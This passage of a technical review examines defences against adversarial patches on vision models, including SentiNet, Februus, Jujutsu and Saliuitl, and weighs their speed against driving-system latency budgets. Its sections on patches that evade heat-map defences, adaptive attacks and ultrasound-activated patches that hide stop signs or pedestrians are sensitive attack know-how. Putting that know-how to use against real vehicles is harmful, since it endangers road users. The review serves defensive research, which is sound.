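The GAIN results count against an obvious explanation, that Chou and colleagues needed patches that work on any image while most of the patches in the other study had to work on only one. On the same network and collection of photographs, the universal patches were nearly as effective as the image-specific ones, and the heat map showed even less heat on them. One universal patch produced the label "cow" on only 34.3% of images, but the other 19 each succeeded on more than 84%.

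Position may matter more. Subramanya and colleagues trained each patch for one fixed place in the image. Chou and colleagues used the method of Brown and colleagues, which requires a patch to work at random places, sizes and angles. A sticker on a road has to do this too, because it moves across the frame and grows as the car approaches. Having fewer classes may also have helped, since a patch on GAIN had to beat only 19 other labels, while one on an ImageNet classifier has to beat 999.

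Patch size probably explains less. In SentiNet's main test, the patches covered about a quarter of the image. If the adaptive patches did too, they had to keep the heat map values low over about three times as much area. But a larger patch also gives the attacker more pixels to work with, and the 7% patches in the Jujutsu test did no better. The choice of network also explains little. SentiNet's VGG16 is very similar to VGG19, and the hidden patches did better on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, which are less similar.

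The two groups also meant different things by "hidden". VGG19's last heat map has 14 by 14 cells, and a 64-pixel patch in the corner covers 16 of them. Suppose an object elsewhere fills 40 cells at full heat, the patch's cells are at a fifth of full heat, and all the others are at zero. The patch's share is then

$$\frac{16 \times 0.2}{40 \times 1 + 16 \times 0.2} \approx 7.4\%$$

This is below the 8.2% the patch would have if the heat were spread evenly, so the patch is well hidden by the measure Subramanya and colleagues use. But all 16 cells are above SentiNet's threshold of 15% of the maximum, so the mask would cover the whole patch. Some of the image-specific patches on VGG19 may be like this.

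The universal patches are harder to explain away. For the mask to contain a whole patch, each of its 16 cells must be at 0.15 or more. Even if all the other 180 cells were at full heat, the patch would hold at least

$$\frac{16 \times 0.15}{180 + 16 \times 0.15} \approx 1.3\%$$

of the total. The average was 0.9%, and real heat maps are mostly far below their maximum, so on a map of this size SentiNet's mask would usually miss at least part of the patch.

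Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate contributions remain uncertain. Subramanya and colleagues' result is more informative because they produced hidden patches, which proves that such patches exist, whereas Chou and colleagues showed only that one way of searching rarely found one. In SentiNet's favour, the hidden patches were digital, in a known position, and were never tested against a complete defence.

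Newer work suggests that an attacker may not need the second objective. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) designed patches to be invisible to people by changing pixels mainly where the image is already busy and by preserving their base colour. Each patch was made for one photograph and covered 14% of it. The objective did not penalise heat at the patch, but the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map still lay outside the patch in 54% to 81% of cases, depending on the network. These patches succeeded against Jujutsu 99.8% of the time, while Brown and colleagues' patch never did.

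A patch can miss the hottest point and still be inside the mask, so those percentages overstate how many would escape SentiNet. Each patch also took about 19 seconds to make on a powerful GPU and required the photograph first, so an attacker couldn't make one for a frame the car hasn't recorded yet. Dutta and Zhang did print some patches designed to cause any wrong label. These worked 70% of the time, but were tested on only five kinds of object, with five photographs of each.

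### Hiding attacks on detectors

In *We Can Always Catch You*, Liang, Li and Huang (2021) used Thys and colleagues' method to make patches that hide people from YOLO. The patch was usually the hottest part of the heat map for "person", although in principle a patch that makes a detector miss people should not show up in that map.

This is probably because the attack lowers YOLO's objectness score, which is separate from its score for "person". For about half of the patch's pixels, a change that lowers objectness also raises the Grad-CAM score. The same is true of only 8% of ordinary pixels.

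Liang and colleagues turned this into a simple defence that paints the hottest 15% of pixels grey and runs the detector on the result. It recovered 46 of the 50 people the patches had hidden and took about 85 milliseconds per image, far less than SentiNet. They then adjusted the same patches to lower their Grad-CAM scores while keeping objectness low, and 28 of the 50 evaded the defence, up from four. The heat was largely a by-product of how the original patches were made, and an attacker who knew about it could often remove it.

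This pattern is common in patch defences. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares many of them under the same conditions and concludes that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. The more robust defences tend to use complex or random processing, or to rely on properties that all patches share.

### Large patches and inactive ones

A large enough patch can also evade SentiNet even when it is inside the mask. In SentiNet's noise test, a large patch gives results similar to a close-up of an ordinary object, because noise of the same shape also lowers the classifier's confidence. Chou and colleagues found that patches covering more than about 35% of the image could fall below the decision boundary if they were partly transparent, while still fooling the classifier 90% of the time. Transparency probably helps by slightly reducing the number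 of clean images that change label, which may be enough because the boundary is high for large regions.

A square patch of that size is 59% as wide as the image. No sticker will fill that much of a car's camera frame, but some systems crop each sign out of the frame and classify the crop. SentiNet's stop-sign test used such crops, and in a crop, a sticker over a third of the sign could come close to the limit.

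*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes patches that do nothing until the attacker plays ultrasound at the camera. The sound disturbs the motion sensors that steady the picture, and the resulting blur activates the patch. In outdoor tests with a small autonomous vehicle moving at 5 km/h, active patches hid a stop sign from the detector in all of the best 150 consecutive frames, and patches meant to make the detector report an object that wasn't there succeeded in 86.4%. The sound worked from up to about 6 metres away.

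The TPatch paper tested whether a defender could find the patch before the attack. It assumed that the defender already knew the target class, which favors the defender, and kept the 30% of pixels with the most Grad-CAM heat. It also tried BagNet, a classifier that judges small pieces of the image separately, which makes it easier to see which piece produced a label. Both methods located ordinary adversarial patches very well, but neither ever masked an entire inactive TPatch, and both did worse on it than on a patch of random pixels.

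Training discourages the patch from having any effect while it is inactive, so an accurate heat map should leave it out. Once activated, it works like any other patch, and the same methods should be able to find it. But a survey car that drives the route in advance to look for patches would miss the inactive patch, so the defence has to run in the target car during the attack, quickly enough for the car to react.

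### How a patch's influence can escape the map

An active patch has to influence the output, but Grad-CAM need not show where the influence came from. One reason is that it averages the gradient over each feature map. Take a single feature map of 2 by 2 cells, with the patch at the top left and an ordinary object at the bottom right:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{gradients} = \begin{pmatrix}9 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

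The average gradient is 2, so Grad-CAM doubles the value of every cell, which gives 2 for the patch and 16 for the object. A threshold of 15% of the maximum is 2.4, so the mask contains only the object. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead gives 9 for the patch and −8 for the object. The patch raised the score and the object lowered it, which is the opposite of what one would infer from the mask.

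*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposes this cell-by-cell multiplication as a replacement. The paper proves that the method shows exactly which cells raised the score in any network whose last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. Such a layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of all the cells. The method uses the same gradients as Grad-CAM, so it should take about as long.

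It would not solve the whole problem. Many networks, including ResNet-34, average each feature map over all its cells just before the final layer. The gradient is then the same in every cell, and Draelos and Carin show that the two methods produce identical maps from the last convolutional layer. Yet Subramanya and colleagues hid patches on ResNet-34 too. This could happen in at least two ways. Each cell in a late layer depends on a large area of the image, so a patch can create features in cells beyond its own borders. A patch can also change the prediction by lowering the scores of other classes, which the map for the winning class does not show.

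Covering parts of the image and watching the output is a more direct test. Subramanya and colleagues tested their hidden patches this way by sliding a small black box across the image and mapping how far the target's score fell at each position. On GAIN, the patches held 31.6% of the heat in this map, compared with 3.2% in the Grad-CAM map. They were still much less visible than ordinary patches, which held 80.4%, perhaps because a small box leaves most of the patch working.

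If the box covers the whole patch, however, none of the attacker's pixels reach the network. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so they have to try many positions. Moving an 80-pixel box in steps of 16 pixels is sure to cover a 64-pixel patch anywhere in a 224-pixel image, but it takes 10 × 10 = 100 forward passes. At the speeds Johnson measured for VGG16, these would take between 0.26 and 0.7 seconds, and the defender would still have to decide which of the 100 predictions to trust.

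## How much time a driving system has for each frame

A driving system usually has at most 100 milliseconds to do all its work on a frame, including looking for patches. Covering 100 positions one after another would take up to 700 milliseconds.

### Where the 100 milliseconds come from

*The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) argues that a driving system must finish processing each camera frame within 100 ms of receiving it, and must take in a new frame at least every 100 ms. To get from a frame to a driving decision, the system has to detect objects, track them, work out where the car is, and plan its path, all within the 100 ms processing limit.

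Lin and colleagues set the limit at 100 ms by comparing self-driving cars with human drivers. Drivers take about 600 ms to react when they expect an interruption and 850 ms when they don't, and the fastest action any driver can perform takes 100 to 150 ms. Lin and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should be faster than that. They add that the limit agrees with specifications from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Udacity, which built a self-driving car, but acknowledge that the real requirement is still largely undefined.

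The 100 ms figure is better read as a design target than as the point where driving becomes dangerous. People with reaction times several times longer drive safely by keeping their distance, and a car can do the same.

The rate at which sensors deliver data is a separate reason for a limit of about this size. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded more than 200 hours of driving by test cars from the company Pony.ai. The cars relied mainly on lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, which delivered a new scan every 100 ms. When a scan took longer than that to process, the response time of the whole system rose much more steeply, because each late scan delayed the next one and every program that needed its result. If each scan takes 120 ms to process and the computer skips none, the delay grows by 20 ms per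 scan and reaches one second after 50 scans, which arrive in five seconds. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves only 33 ms between frames, so a system that takes 100 ms per frame has to work on several frames at once or skip some.

Other papers take the same number from a standard about radio messages. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) cites SAE J2735 for a maximum latency of 100 ms in safety-critical applications. But J2735, SAE's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2022), defines the content of messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment. The performance requirements for safety messages between cars are in a different standard, J2945/1, SAE's *On-Board System Requirements for V2V Safety Communications*. A car broadcasts its speed, heading and location up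 to ten times per second, or once every 100 ms, according to the *V2V Communications Factsheet* from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. That interval is relevant to Hasan and colleagues because they study roadside cameras that trigger radio warnings, but it doesn't justify a 100 ms deadline for a car to interpret its own camera images.

### Distance covered in the meantime

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, write the stopping distance as

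$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} + vL$$

where $v$ is the speed, $a_{\max}$ the strongest braking the car can manage, and $L$ the latency. The first term is the braking distance and the second is the distance the car covers at full speed before it starts to brake. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a latency of 100 ms adds 1.4 metres. SentiNet's 2.5 seconds would add 35 metres, and a 30-frame-per-second camera would deliver 75 frames in that time. The table assumes hard braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s².

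| | 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | 5.0 m | 13.8 m | 55.1 m |
| Added by 100 ms | 0.8 m | 1.4 m | 2.8 m |
| Added by 500 ms | 4.2 m | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |
| Added by 2.5 s | 20.8 m | 34.7 m | 69.4 m |

The same formula gives the time available for an obstacle at a known distance. At 50 km/h, a car that has to stop for a pedestrian 25 metres ahead has

$$L = \frac{25 - 13.8}{13.9} \approx 0.8 \ \text{seconds}$$

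to notice and start braking. If the pedestrian is 16 metres ahead, it has 0.16 seconds. In the road test by Cao and colleagues, the patch hid a pedestrian from the last 4 metres onwards, with the car moving at about 7 km/h. Braking from that speed takes about 0.3 metres, which leaves 1.9 seconds. SentiNet would miss even that deadline, because the car covers 4.9 metres in 2.5 seconds.

### What detection leaves over

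A defence can use only the part of the 100 ms that the rest of the system doesn't. Lin and colleagues built a complete driving system from publicly available algorithms and timed its parts on road footage from one camera, using a Titan X, a consumer GPU. The last column of the table gives the time that only one frame in 10,000 exceeds.

| Step | Average (ms) | Slowest frame in 10,000 (ms) |
|---|---|---|
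| Detecting objects | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| Tracking them | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Finding the car's own position | 20.3 | 54.0 |

Combining the results and planning a path add about 0.6 ms. The system finds the car's position in parallel with detection and tracking, so the steps that come before or after a patch defence take at most about

$$14.3 + 6.4 + 0.6 = 21.3 \ \text{ms}$$

and leave 78.7 ms. A defence that covers a suspected patch also has to run the detector a second time, which reduces this to 64.4 ms. One Grad-CAM map at the speed Piland and colleagues measured, 52 ms, would fit, with 12 ms to spare for deciding whether the hot region is a patch. SentiNet's pasting test would need at least 50 ms for that, even with only ten images of each kind.

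A full-size car may have no time left over for a defence. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) tested a production-ready car designed to drive itself in certain areas without a human standing by. It ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and took 522 ms on average to get from sensor data to a decision. Perception took 281 ms of this, planning 119 ms, preparing the sensor data 91 ms and finding the car's position 31 ms. Most of the total, 369 ms, was spent passing data between programs. He and Shi developed a faster way to do this, which they estimate would reduce the average to 290 ms if every stage used it. The computing alone took about 152 ms. A defence that ran as a separate program would also have to receive the camera images, and timing the defence by itself leaves out that delay.

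Some newer systems replace the chain of programs with one large model that turns camera images into a planned path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model of this kind that drove a test car through city streets. The model takes 99 ms on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a powerful workstation GPU. The paper counts this as real time because the typical limit is 100 ms, but that leaves one millisecond for a defence. The time depends heavily on the software. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports 704 ms for the same model without special optimisation and 155 ms with it.

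A defence can act at fewer points in these models. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) divides the model's work into preprocessing, reasoning, action generation and postprocessing. None of these stages is a separate object detector whose output a defence could correct. A defence that covers the patch has to finish before the reasoning starts, so all of its running time adds to the total.

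With a separate detector, the car can hold every frame until the defence has checked it, which delays its response to everything on the road. Alternatively, it can act on the detector's output at once and correct it once the defence has finished, which delays only its response to whatever the patch was hiding. The second arrangement is better for ordinary driving, but a car that learns about a hidden pedestrian 2.5 seconds late still travels the same 35 metres in that time.

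### The slowest frames

Lin and colleagues apply their limit to the tail latency because some frames can exceed it even when the average is well within it. On a CPU, finding the car's position took 41 ms on average, but 294 ms on the slowest frame in 10,000. At ten frames per second, a frame that slow occurs about every 17 minutes. A system that ran this step on the CPU, and detection and tracking on a GPU, met the limit on average but exceeded it in the tail. In the car He and Shi tested, one result in a hundred took longer than 1,037 ms, about twice the average.

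Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, looked for the causes in Apollo, Baidu's driving system. Apollo took 74 ms on average and 203 ms in the worst case. If a defence added a steady 25 ms, the average would rise to 99 ms, just within the limit, and the worst case to 228 ms.

Traffic is one cause, because with more vehicles and people nearby, Apollo took up to 1.5 times as long to predict their movements and 1.8 times as long to plan a path. Programs sharing a GPU also have to wait for one another. Copying data to the GPU took about 0.5 ms on average but 19 ms in the worst case. A defence that runs alongside the detector on the same GPU can therefore slow it down, even though the detector never waits for the defence's result. Liu and colleagues rearranged the work, which reduced Apollo's average to 52 ms and its worst case to 124 ms, which is still over the limit.

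Zhao and colleagues found that the longest delays usually occurred in heavy traffic and during near-accidents. In one case, a test car was about to enter a junction when an SUV crossed in front of it at high speed. The car recognised the SUV just in time and braked hard. The researchers judge that slightly slower processing would have caused a collision. Late scans came either a few at a time or in unbroken runs of more than 100, which lasted over ten seconds.

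For this reason they think even tail latency is an inadequate measure, since the delay that matters is the one at the moment of danger. A percentile is the same whether 100 late scans are scattered over an hour or come in a row. They are right, but tail latency is still much more informative than the average, and few papers on patch defences give enough data for a reader to work out anything better.

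*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, a 2026 study of the driving models UniAD and VAD, found in simulations that a small share of very slow frames made the car drop additional frames and drive worse. VAD was more sensitive to latency than UniAD, apparently because it drives faster.

### Driving with added delay

Liu and colleagues tested more directly how much time a car has. They delayed its control commands for longer and longer in four dangerous situations until the car crashed.

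| Situation | Speed | Distance | Longest safe latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | 20 km/h | 10.0 m | 622 ms |
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | 35 km/h | 10.0 m | 411 ms |
| Another car cuts in | 25 km/h | 4.7 m | 236 ms |
| Someone appears from behind parked cars | 25 km/h | 3.9 m | 160 ms |

The last situation is the closest to a hiding attack, since the car suddenly has to react to a person it didn't know about. With Apollo's average latency of 74 ms, a defence would have about 86 ms to reveal the person. On Apollo's worst frame it would have no time, because the car would crash even without the delay of a defence. A person with a patch may be in plain view from much further away, which would give a slow defence a better chance.

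Weng and Yun used the CARLA driving simulator to test the effect of adding delay to World on Rails, a convolutional network that turns the image from one camera directly into steering, throttle and braking. The network drove two routes in a town it had seen in training and two in a town it hadn't, each with no traffic, light traffic and heavier traffic, making 12 runs per setting. They tested four versions of the network, which differed in image size and in how they had been retrained.

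| Added delay | Runs that completed the route | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| up to 100 ms | 92–100% | 0–25% |
| 200 ms | 0–8% | 83–100% |

At 150 ms, collisions rose sharply and the completion rate began to fall. Each setting had only 12 runs, so a single run accounts for 8%, but a drop this large in all four versions can't be chance.

This result supports the 100 ms limit but doesn't confirm it, because for delays of 100 ms and more, Weng and Yun also lengthened the interval between commands to match. At 200 ms, the car was acting on old images and also getting new commands only five times per second, compared with 20 at the shortest setting, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The network also controls the pedals and steering wheel directly, so the car keeps following the last steering command until a new one arrives.

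Cars that follow a planned path can cope with much longer delays. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, tested this in simulation and on a full-size car. In simulation, SimLingo, a leading model, had to respond within 500 ms, less time than it needs, and the car repeated its last command whenever the model was late. The car collided on 80 to 90% of routes. In a separate test, they froze the camera image for up to one or three seconds at a time while the model kept planning with current readings of the car's speed and position. The collision rate stayed close to normal.

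The real car drove a 143-metre route with one right turn, at no more than 4 metres per second (14 km/h). One model, which already took 0.8 seconds, still completed all three trips when Huang and colleagues delayed its plans by another second. When they delayed its plans by two extra seconds, the safety driver had to take over on both trips.

These results rule out 100 ms as a universal limit, but they support slower patch defences less than they seem to. A car can follow an old plan because the road hasn't moved, and it can correct for its own movement using up-to-date readings of its speed and position. Those readings don't reveal a pedestrian who was missing from the image used to make the plan. The field test also used quiet roads at low speed, where the car travels 4 metres in one second, compared with 14 metres at 50 km/h.

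### From a research computer to a car

Researchers usually time a defence on a powerful GPU running nothing else. A car's computer may be much slower. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) tested two driving models on a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer mounted in the vehicle. The models took an average of 1.7 and 5.1 seconds per plan. An acceleration method cut this to 0.87 and 3.7 seconds, which is still far longer than Alpamayo-R1 takes on a workstation GPU, though some of that gap may come from the models rather than the hardware.

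Huang and colleagues ran five models on the same type of GPU in the laboratory and in the vehicle, and for three of them the times differed by more than 10%. Computing is also only part of the delay. One model needed 1.03 seconds to compute a plan, but 1.5 seconds passed between the capture of its newest image and the finished plan, because the system also had to prepare the images and wait for the next one to arrive. Of the six models they measured on board, five met the deadline of 1.2 seconds on computing time alone, but only three met it when Huang and colleagues counted the whole delay and looked at the slowest 5% of plans.

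Each additional camera gives the defence more images to check. Lin and colleagues timed one camera but assume a car with eight, each with its own copy of the computing hardware. A defence that takes 20 ms per image would need 160 ms to check eight images in turn on one GPU. Giving every camera its own GPU avoids the wait but uses a lot of power. Lin and colleagues estimate that even without a defence, a system with all its main steps on GPUs would use enough power, including for storage and cooling, to shorten an electric car's range by up to 12%. Checking only the front camera would take less computation, and it would cover most signs and pedestrians in the car's path.

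Processing time also depends on image size. Some of the designs in the Lin study met the limit with Full HD images (1,920 by 1,080 pixels), but none did at the next size up. A Full HD frame has 41 times as many pixels as the 224-pixel-square images common in tests of patch defences. Shrinking the frame to that size would save time, but a sheet of paper on a distant pedestrian might then cover only a pixel or two.

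Finally, a car may not act on the first frame in which a defence succeeds. To avoid braking for objects that aren't there, Apollo begins to track a new object only after detecting it in a certain number of recent frames. Suppose it requires three detections in the last ten frames. A defence that checks every third frame could detect the pedestrian in frames 1, 4 and 7. At 30 frames per second, the car would then start tracking the pedestrian 0.2 seconds after frame 1, plus the latency of the defence. SentiNet would check only one frame in 75, so it could never make three detections within ten frames.

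## Februus, Jujutsu and later methods that drop the region search

Selective search takes 2 of the 2.5 seconds quoted for SentiNet, so leaving it out is the obvious way to make the defence faster. But a method without the search needs another way to separate the patch from ordinary objects in the mask, or it will sometimes remove parts of those objects too.

Four later methods drop the region search, and only Februus uses a class activation map (Grad-CAM). Jujutsu uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the image's pixels. Saliuitl adds up how strongly an early layer of the network responds at each place, whatever the class. Concept-Based Masking maps the patterns that matter most for the predicted class. Februus, Jujutsu and Saliuitl also fill in the region they remove (inpainting), so that the network has a better chance of recognising what the patch covered.

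### Februus

*Februus* is designed to defend against trojan triggers. It computes the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, scales it to between 0 and 1, and covers the region with the highest values with a box of neutral colour. An inpainting network fills the box, and the classifier labels the result. Februus does this to every image without testing whether the region was a trigger, so it relies on the inpainting to restore what the box covered in clean images.

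Februus uses one threshold per task, chosen to remove the largest region possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on test images below 2%. The thresholds were 0.8 for German traffic signs, 0.5 for Belgian ones, and 0.7 for both faces and small everyday photographs. If these are cut-offs on the scaled heat map, as the description in *Jujutsu* implies, Februus removes only the area around the peak, whereas SentiNet keeps everything above 0.15.

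The inpainting network is a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator fills the hole and trains against discriminators, which try to distinguish the result from an untouched photograph. Februus has two discriminators, one for the whole picture and one for the filled region, because a fill can suit the scene and still look wrong up close. The researchers trained the GAN on clean images with holes of random size, shape and position, and also penalised the generator for differences from the original pixels. This training requires no labels or examples of attacks. Covering the region without repairing it reduced accuracy by up to 10%.

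In the traffic-sign tests, the trigger was a Post-it note on German signs and a flower sticker on Belgian ones. The researchers added both digitally.

| | German signs | Belgian signs |
|---|---|---|
| Image size (pixels) | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Attack success without Februus | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success with Februus | 0.00% | 0.12% |
| Signs with a trigger read correctly, with Februus | 96.64% | 96.98% |
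| Clean signs read correctly, without Februus | 96.78% | 97.04% |
| Clean signs read correctly, with Februus | 95.13% | 95.60% |

With Februus running, the networks classify signs that carry a trigger slightly more accurately than clean ones. This is probably because Februus removes the hottest region, which on a clean sign is the part the network relies on most. Accuracy on clean signs drops by about 1.5 percentage points, and nearly all the signs a car passes are clean.

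On German traffic signs, accuracy after the repair began to fall once the trigger covered more than 14% of the image. At 25%, the trigger worked only 1.93% of the time, but the network read just 80.61% of the signs correctly. A sticker that size would hide much of a sign, so the repair causes only part of the drop.

On an RTX 2080, a consumer GPU, Februus took 6 to 8 ms per image on the traffic signs and small photographs, and 30 ms on faces with VGG16. The paper gives 23.3 seconds for SentiNet on the face task, which would make Februus about 800 times as fast. Chou and colleagues measured 4.9 seconds for SentiNet on older hardware, and compared with that figure Februus is about 160 times as fast.

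The paper also compares the 30 ms with the 100 ms deadline for driving and concludes that Februus is more than fast enough. But the traffic-sign times are for images already cropped to one sign. A car would first have to find and crop each sign, and processing five signs from a frame one after another would take up to 40 ms.

Februus is also much weaker against adversarial patches than against trojan triggers. After reproducing its published results on trojans, the Jujutsu researchers tested it on a face-recognition network attacked with patches. With Februus, the network labelled 0.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 37.26% with Jujutsu. They argue that a patch's influence can fall below Februus's fixed threshold. A high threshold may also remove only part of the patch, and the remaining part can be enough for the attack to work. In one of Jujutsu's tests on ImageNet, more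 than 40% of attacks still worked after the inpainting network had replaced a random quarter of the suspect pixels.

### Jujutsu

Jujutsu computes how much a small change to each pixel would alter the score of the predicted class. This gives a value for every pixel, where Grad-CAM gives one for each cell of a late layer, but the values fluctuate a lot between neighbouring pixels. Jujutsu therefore uses SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

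$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F_c(x + \varepsilon_i)}{\partial x}$$

where $F_c$ is the score of the predicted class $c$, $n$ the number of copies and $\varepsilon_i$ the random noise added to copy $i$.

The single highest value on this map may still lie on a natural feature, so Jujutsu applies an averaging filter, which replaces each value with the mean of a window around it. Take a window of 3 by 3 pixels, first over a sharp natural detail and then over part of a patch:

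$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&9&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \to 1, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}4&4&4\\4&4&4\\4&4&4\end{pmatrix} \to 4$$

The natural detail has the highest single value, but the patch has the higher average. A patch has to override the rest of the picture from a small area, so most of its pixels have some influence. A real object's influence tends to be concentrated in scattered details, with less important pixels between them. On patches covering 10% of the image, the filter raised Jujutsu's detection rate from 91.9% to 98.4%.

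The window is 51 pixels wide, which suits the patches in the main tests. Those patches covered 5% to 7% of the image, so on a 224-pixel-square image they were 50 to 59 pixels wide and filled nearly the whole window. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels would fill only 15% of the window, and averaging would dilute its influence. The researchers left out patches below 5% because they found that patches that small no longer worked on arbitrary images. A patch on a distant sign may be that small in the camera frame, although it could be large in a crop of the sign.

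Jujutsu then draws a box of 102 by 102 pixels, about a fifth of the image, around the highest point. To confirm the finding, it pastes the box's contents onto two clean images and raises an alarm only if both are then given the suspect image's label. SentiNet uses 200 images per mask, half of them to rule out regions that change labels only because of their size. Jujutsu reduces that problem by pasting the box over the part of the clean image that least influences its label, which the defender can find in advance. This cut false alarms to 1.55%, compared with 2.9% when the box was pasted at random.

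| Clean images used | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.79% | 4.78% |
| 2 | 97.58% | 1.76% |
| 3 | 96.40% | 0.82% |

After an alarm, a GAN called PICNet fills in the box and the classifier labels the repaired image. If the label hasn't changed, Jujutsu dismisses the alarm, since removing a real patch should have changed it. Across four image datasets, this second check reduced false alarms from an average of 3.33% to 0.71%. The remaining false alarms are harmful because each replaces the classifier's original label with a different one.

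On ImageNet, Jujutsu detected 96.9% of attacks with 1.7% false alarms, and the network labelled 77.5% of the attacked images correctly after the repair. Covering the box without inpainting gave 75.2%, so inpainting added little. It helped far more with faces, where accuracy rose from 48.1% to 64.6%. When Jujutsu removed only a quarter of the pixels in the box, inpainting made things worse on ImageNet, with 42.0% correct compared with 58.2% for covering alone. The GAN fills in missing pixels based on the surrounding ones, and in this case most of those belonged to the patch.

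In the same ImageNet tests, SentiNet detected 73.0% of attacks and raised false alarms on 7.7% of clean images. Chou and colleagues had reported a 98.5% detection rate for patches covering a quarter of the picture. The Jujutsu researchers attribute the missed attacks to SentiNet's subtraction step, which can delete the patch along with the region that two classes share. But the original SentiNet also tests the full mask, so if they followed that design, the subtraction step can't explain all the missed attacks. Their patches were also much smaller than those in SentiNet's own test, which may explain some of the difference.

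The researchers also tested Jujutsu on video of a phone, rather than a road. They filmed the phone with and without Brown and colleagues' printed patch beside it, for about 430 frames each. The patch fooled the network in 80% of the frames that contained it, and Jujutsu detected 95.9% of those attacks. The researchers had to enlarge the box to 142 pixels because the printed patch took up more of the picture. A car would need to make that adjustment continuously as it approached a patch.

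Jujutsu's pasting test, like SentiNet's, can miss patches made for a single photograph, such as Dutta and Zhang's. The researchers extended Jujutsu to several patches by repeating detection and repair until the suspect region looked harmless. This version still detected 96% of attacks with two or three patches, but the share of images labelled correctly fell to 73.1% with two and 47.0% with three.

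On an RTX 3090, a faster consumer GPU than the one used for Februus, detection took 345.7 ms per image. SmoothGrad accounted for 340 ms of this, because it ran the network forward and backward on 15 noisy copies. The paper suggests replacing it with a map that needs only part of one forward pass and is 1,456 times as fast, which would give

$$345.7 - 340 + \frac{340}{1456} \approx 5.9 \ \text{ms}$$

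The researchers did not run Jujutsu with this map, so nobody knows whether it would find patches as reliably. The estimate also leaves out the time needed for repair. They report that repair takes less than 7.6 ms on average when under 1% of images contain a patch, but that average includes all the images that needed no repair. If one image in 100 needs repair, each repair could take several hundred milliseconds and the average would still be 7.6 ms. The delay would fall on the frames in which a patch puts the car in danger.

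### Saliuitl

Februus depends on one threshold, and an attacker who knows it can try to keep the patch below it. In Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), *SpaNN*, the proposed remedy is to use many thresholds and watch how the picture changes from one to the next. Suppose a clean image and a patched one each produce a map with six cells, with these values as shares of the maximum:

| | Values | Cells above 0.45 | Above 0.65 | Above 0.85 |
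|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Patched | 1.0, 0.95, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A detector can separate the two images by counting cells above each of the three thresholds, because as the threshold rises the count falls steadily for the clean image and stays level for the patched one. The count above 0.65 alone isn't enough. To fool a detector that uses all three, an attacker has to imitate the clean image's count at each threshold.

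The same group added a repair step in *Saliuitl* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, CVPR 2025). Saliuitl makes its map by summing all the feature maps of an early layer. This requires no gradients and doesn't depend on any class, so it avoids the difficulty Grad-CAM has with hiding attacks.

Saliuitl applies 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95% of the map's maximum. At each threshold, it groups neighbouring cells that remain into clusters, then records the number of remaining cells, the number of clusters, the average distance between cells within a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters. A small neural network turns the resulting four curves, each with 20 points, into a score for how likely the image is to contain a patch. Unlike SentiNet, this detector has to learn from examples of attacks, but Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained it on single patches only and, for object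 detection, tested it on a different patch.

If the score is high enough, Saliuitl starts the repair. It fills in the pixels behind the clustered cells at the highest threshold and runs the vision model again. It then lowers the threshold, fills in a larger area, and repeats. With an object detector, it adds any newly detected objects to the original list. It stops when the area to fill would reach half the image or, with a classifier, as soon as the label changes. The filling method, biharmonic inpainting, needs no trained network. It smoothly extends the surrounding colours across the hole, so it can remove a patch but can't redraw the lettering on a sign.

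Saliuitl removes the cells themselves and draws no box, so it needs no assumption about the number, size or shape of patches. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested it against hiding patches on YOLOv2, using 288 photographs of pedestrians. They counted an image as recovered if the defended detector gave the right output, and as lost if the defence spoiled the output for the clean version. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

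| Attack | Images on which it worked | Recovered | Clean versions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 66 | 39 (59%) | 1 |
| Two patches on one person | 62 | 24 (39%) | 0 |
| Triangular patch | 57 | 27 (47%) | 3 |
| One patch on every object | 179 | 85 (47%) | 0 |

Against attacks on an ImageNet classifier, it recovered 89% of images with one patch and 84% with four. Recovery fell to 51% with triangular patches, which the researchers suspect is because convolutional networks build their feature maps with square filters.

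These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that worked best for each attack, while a defender has to choose one in advance.

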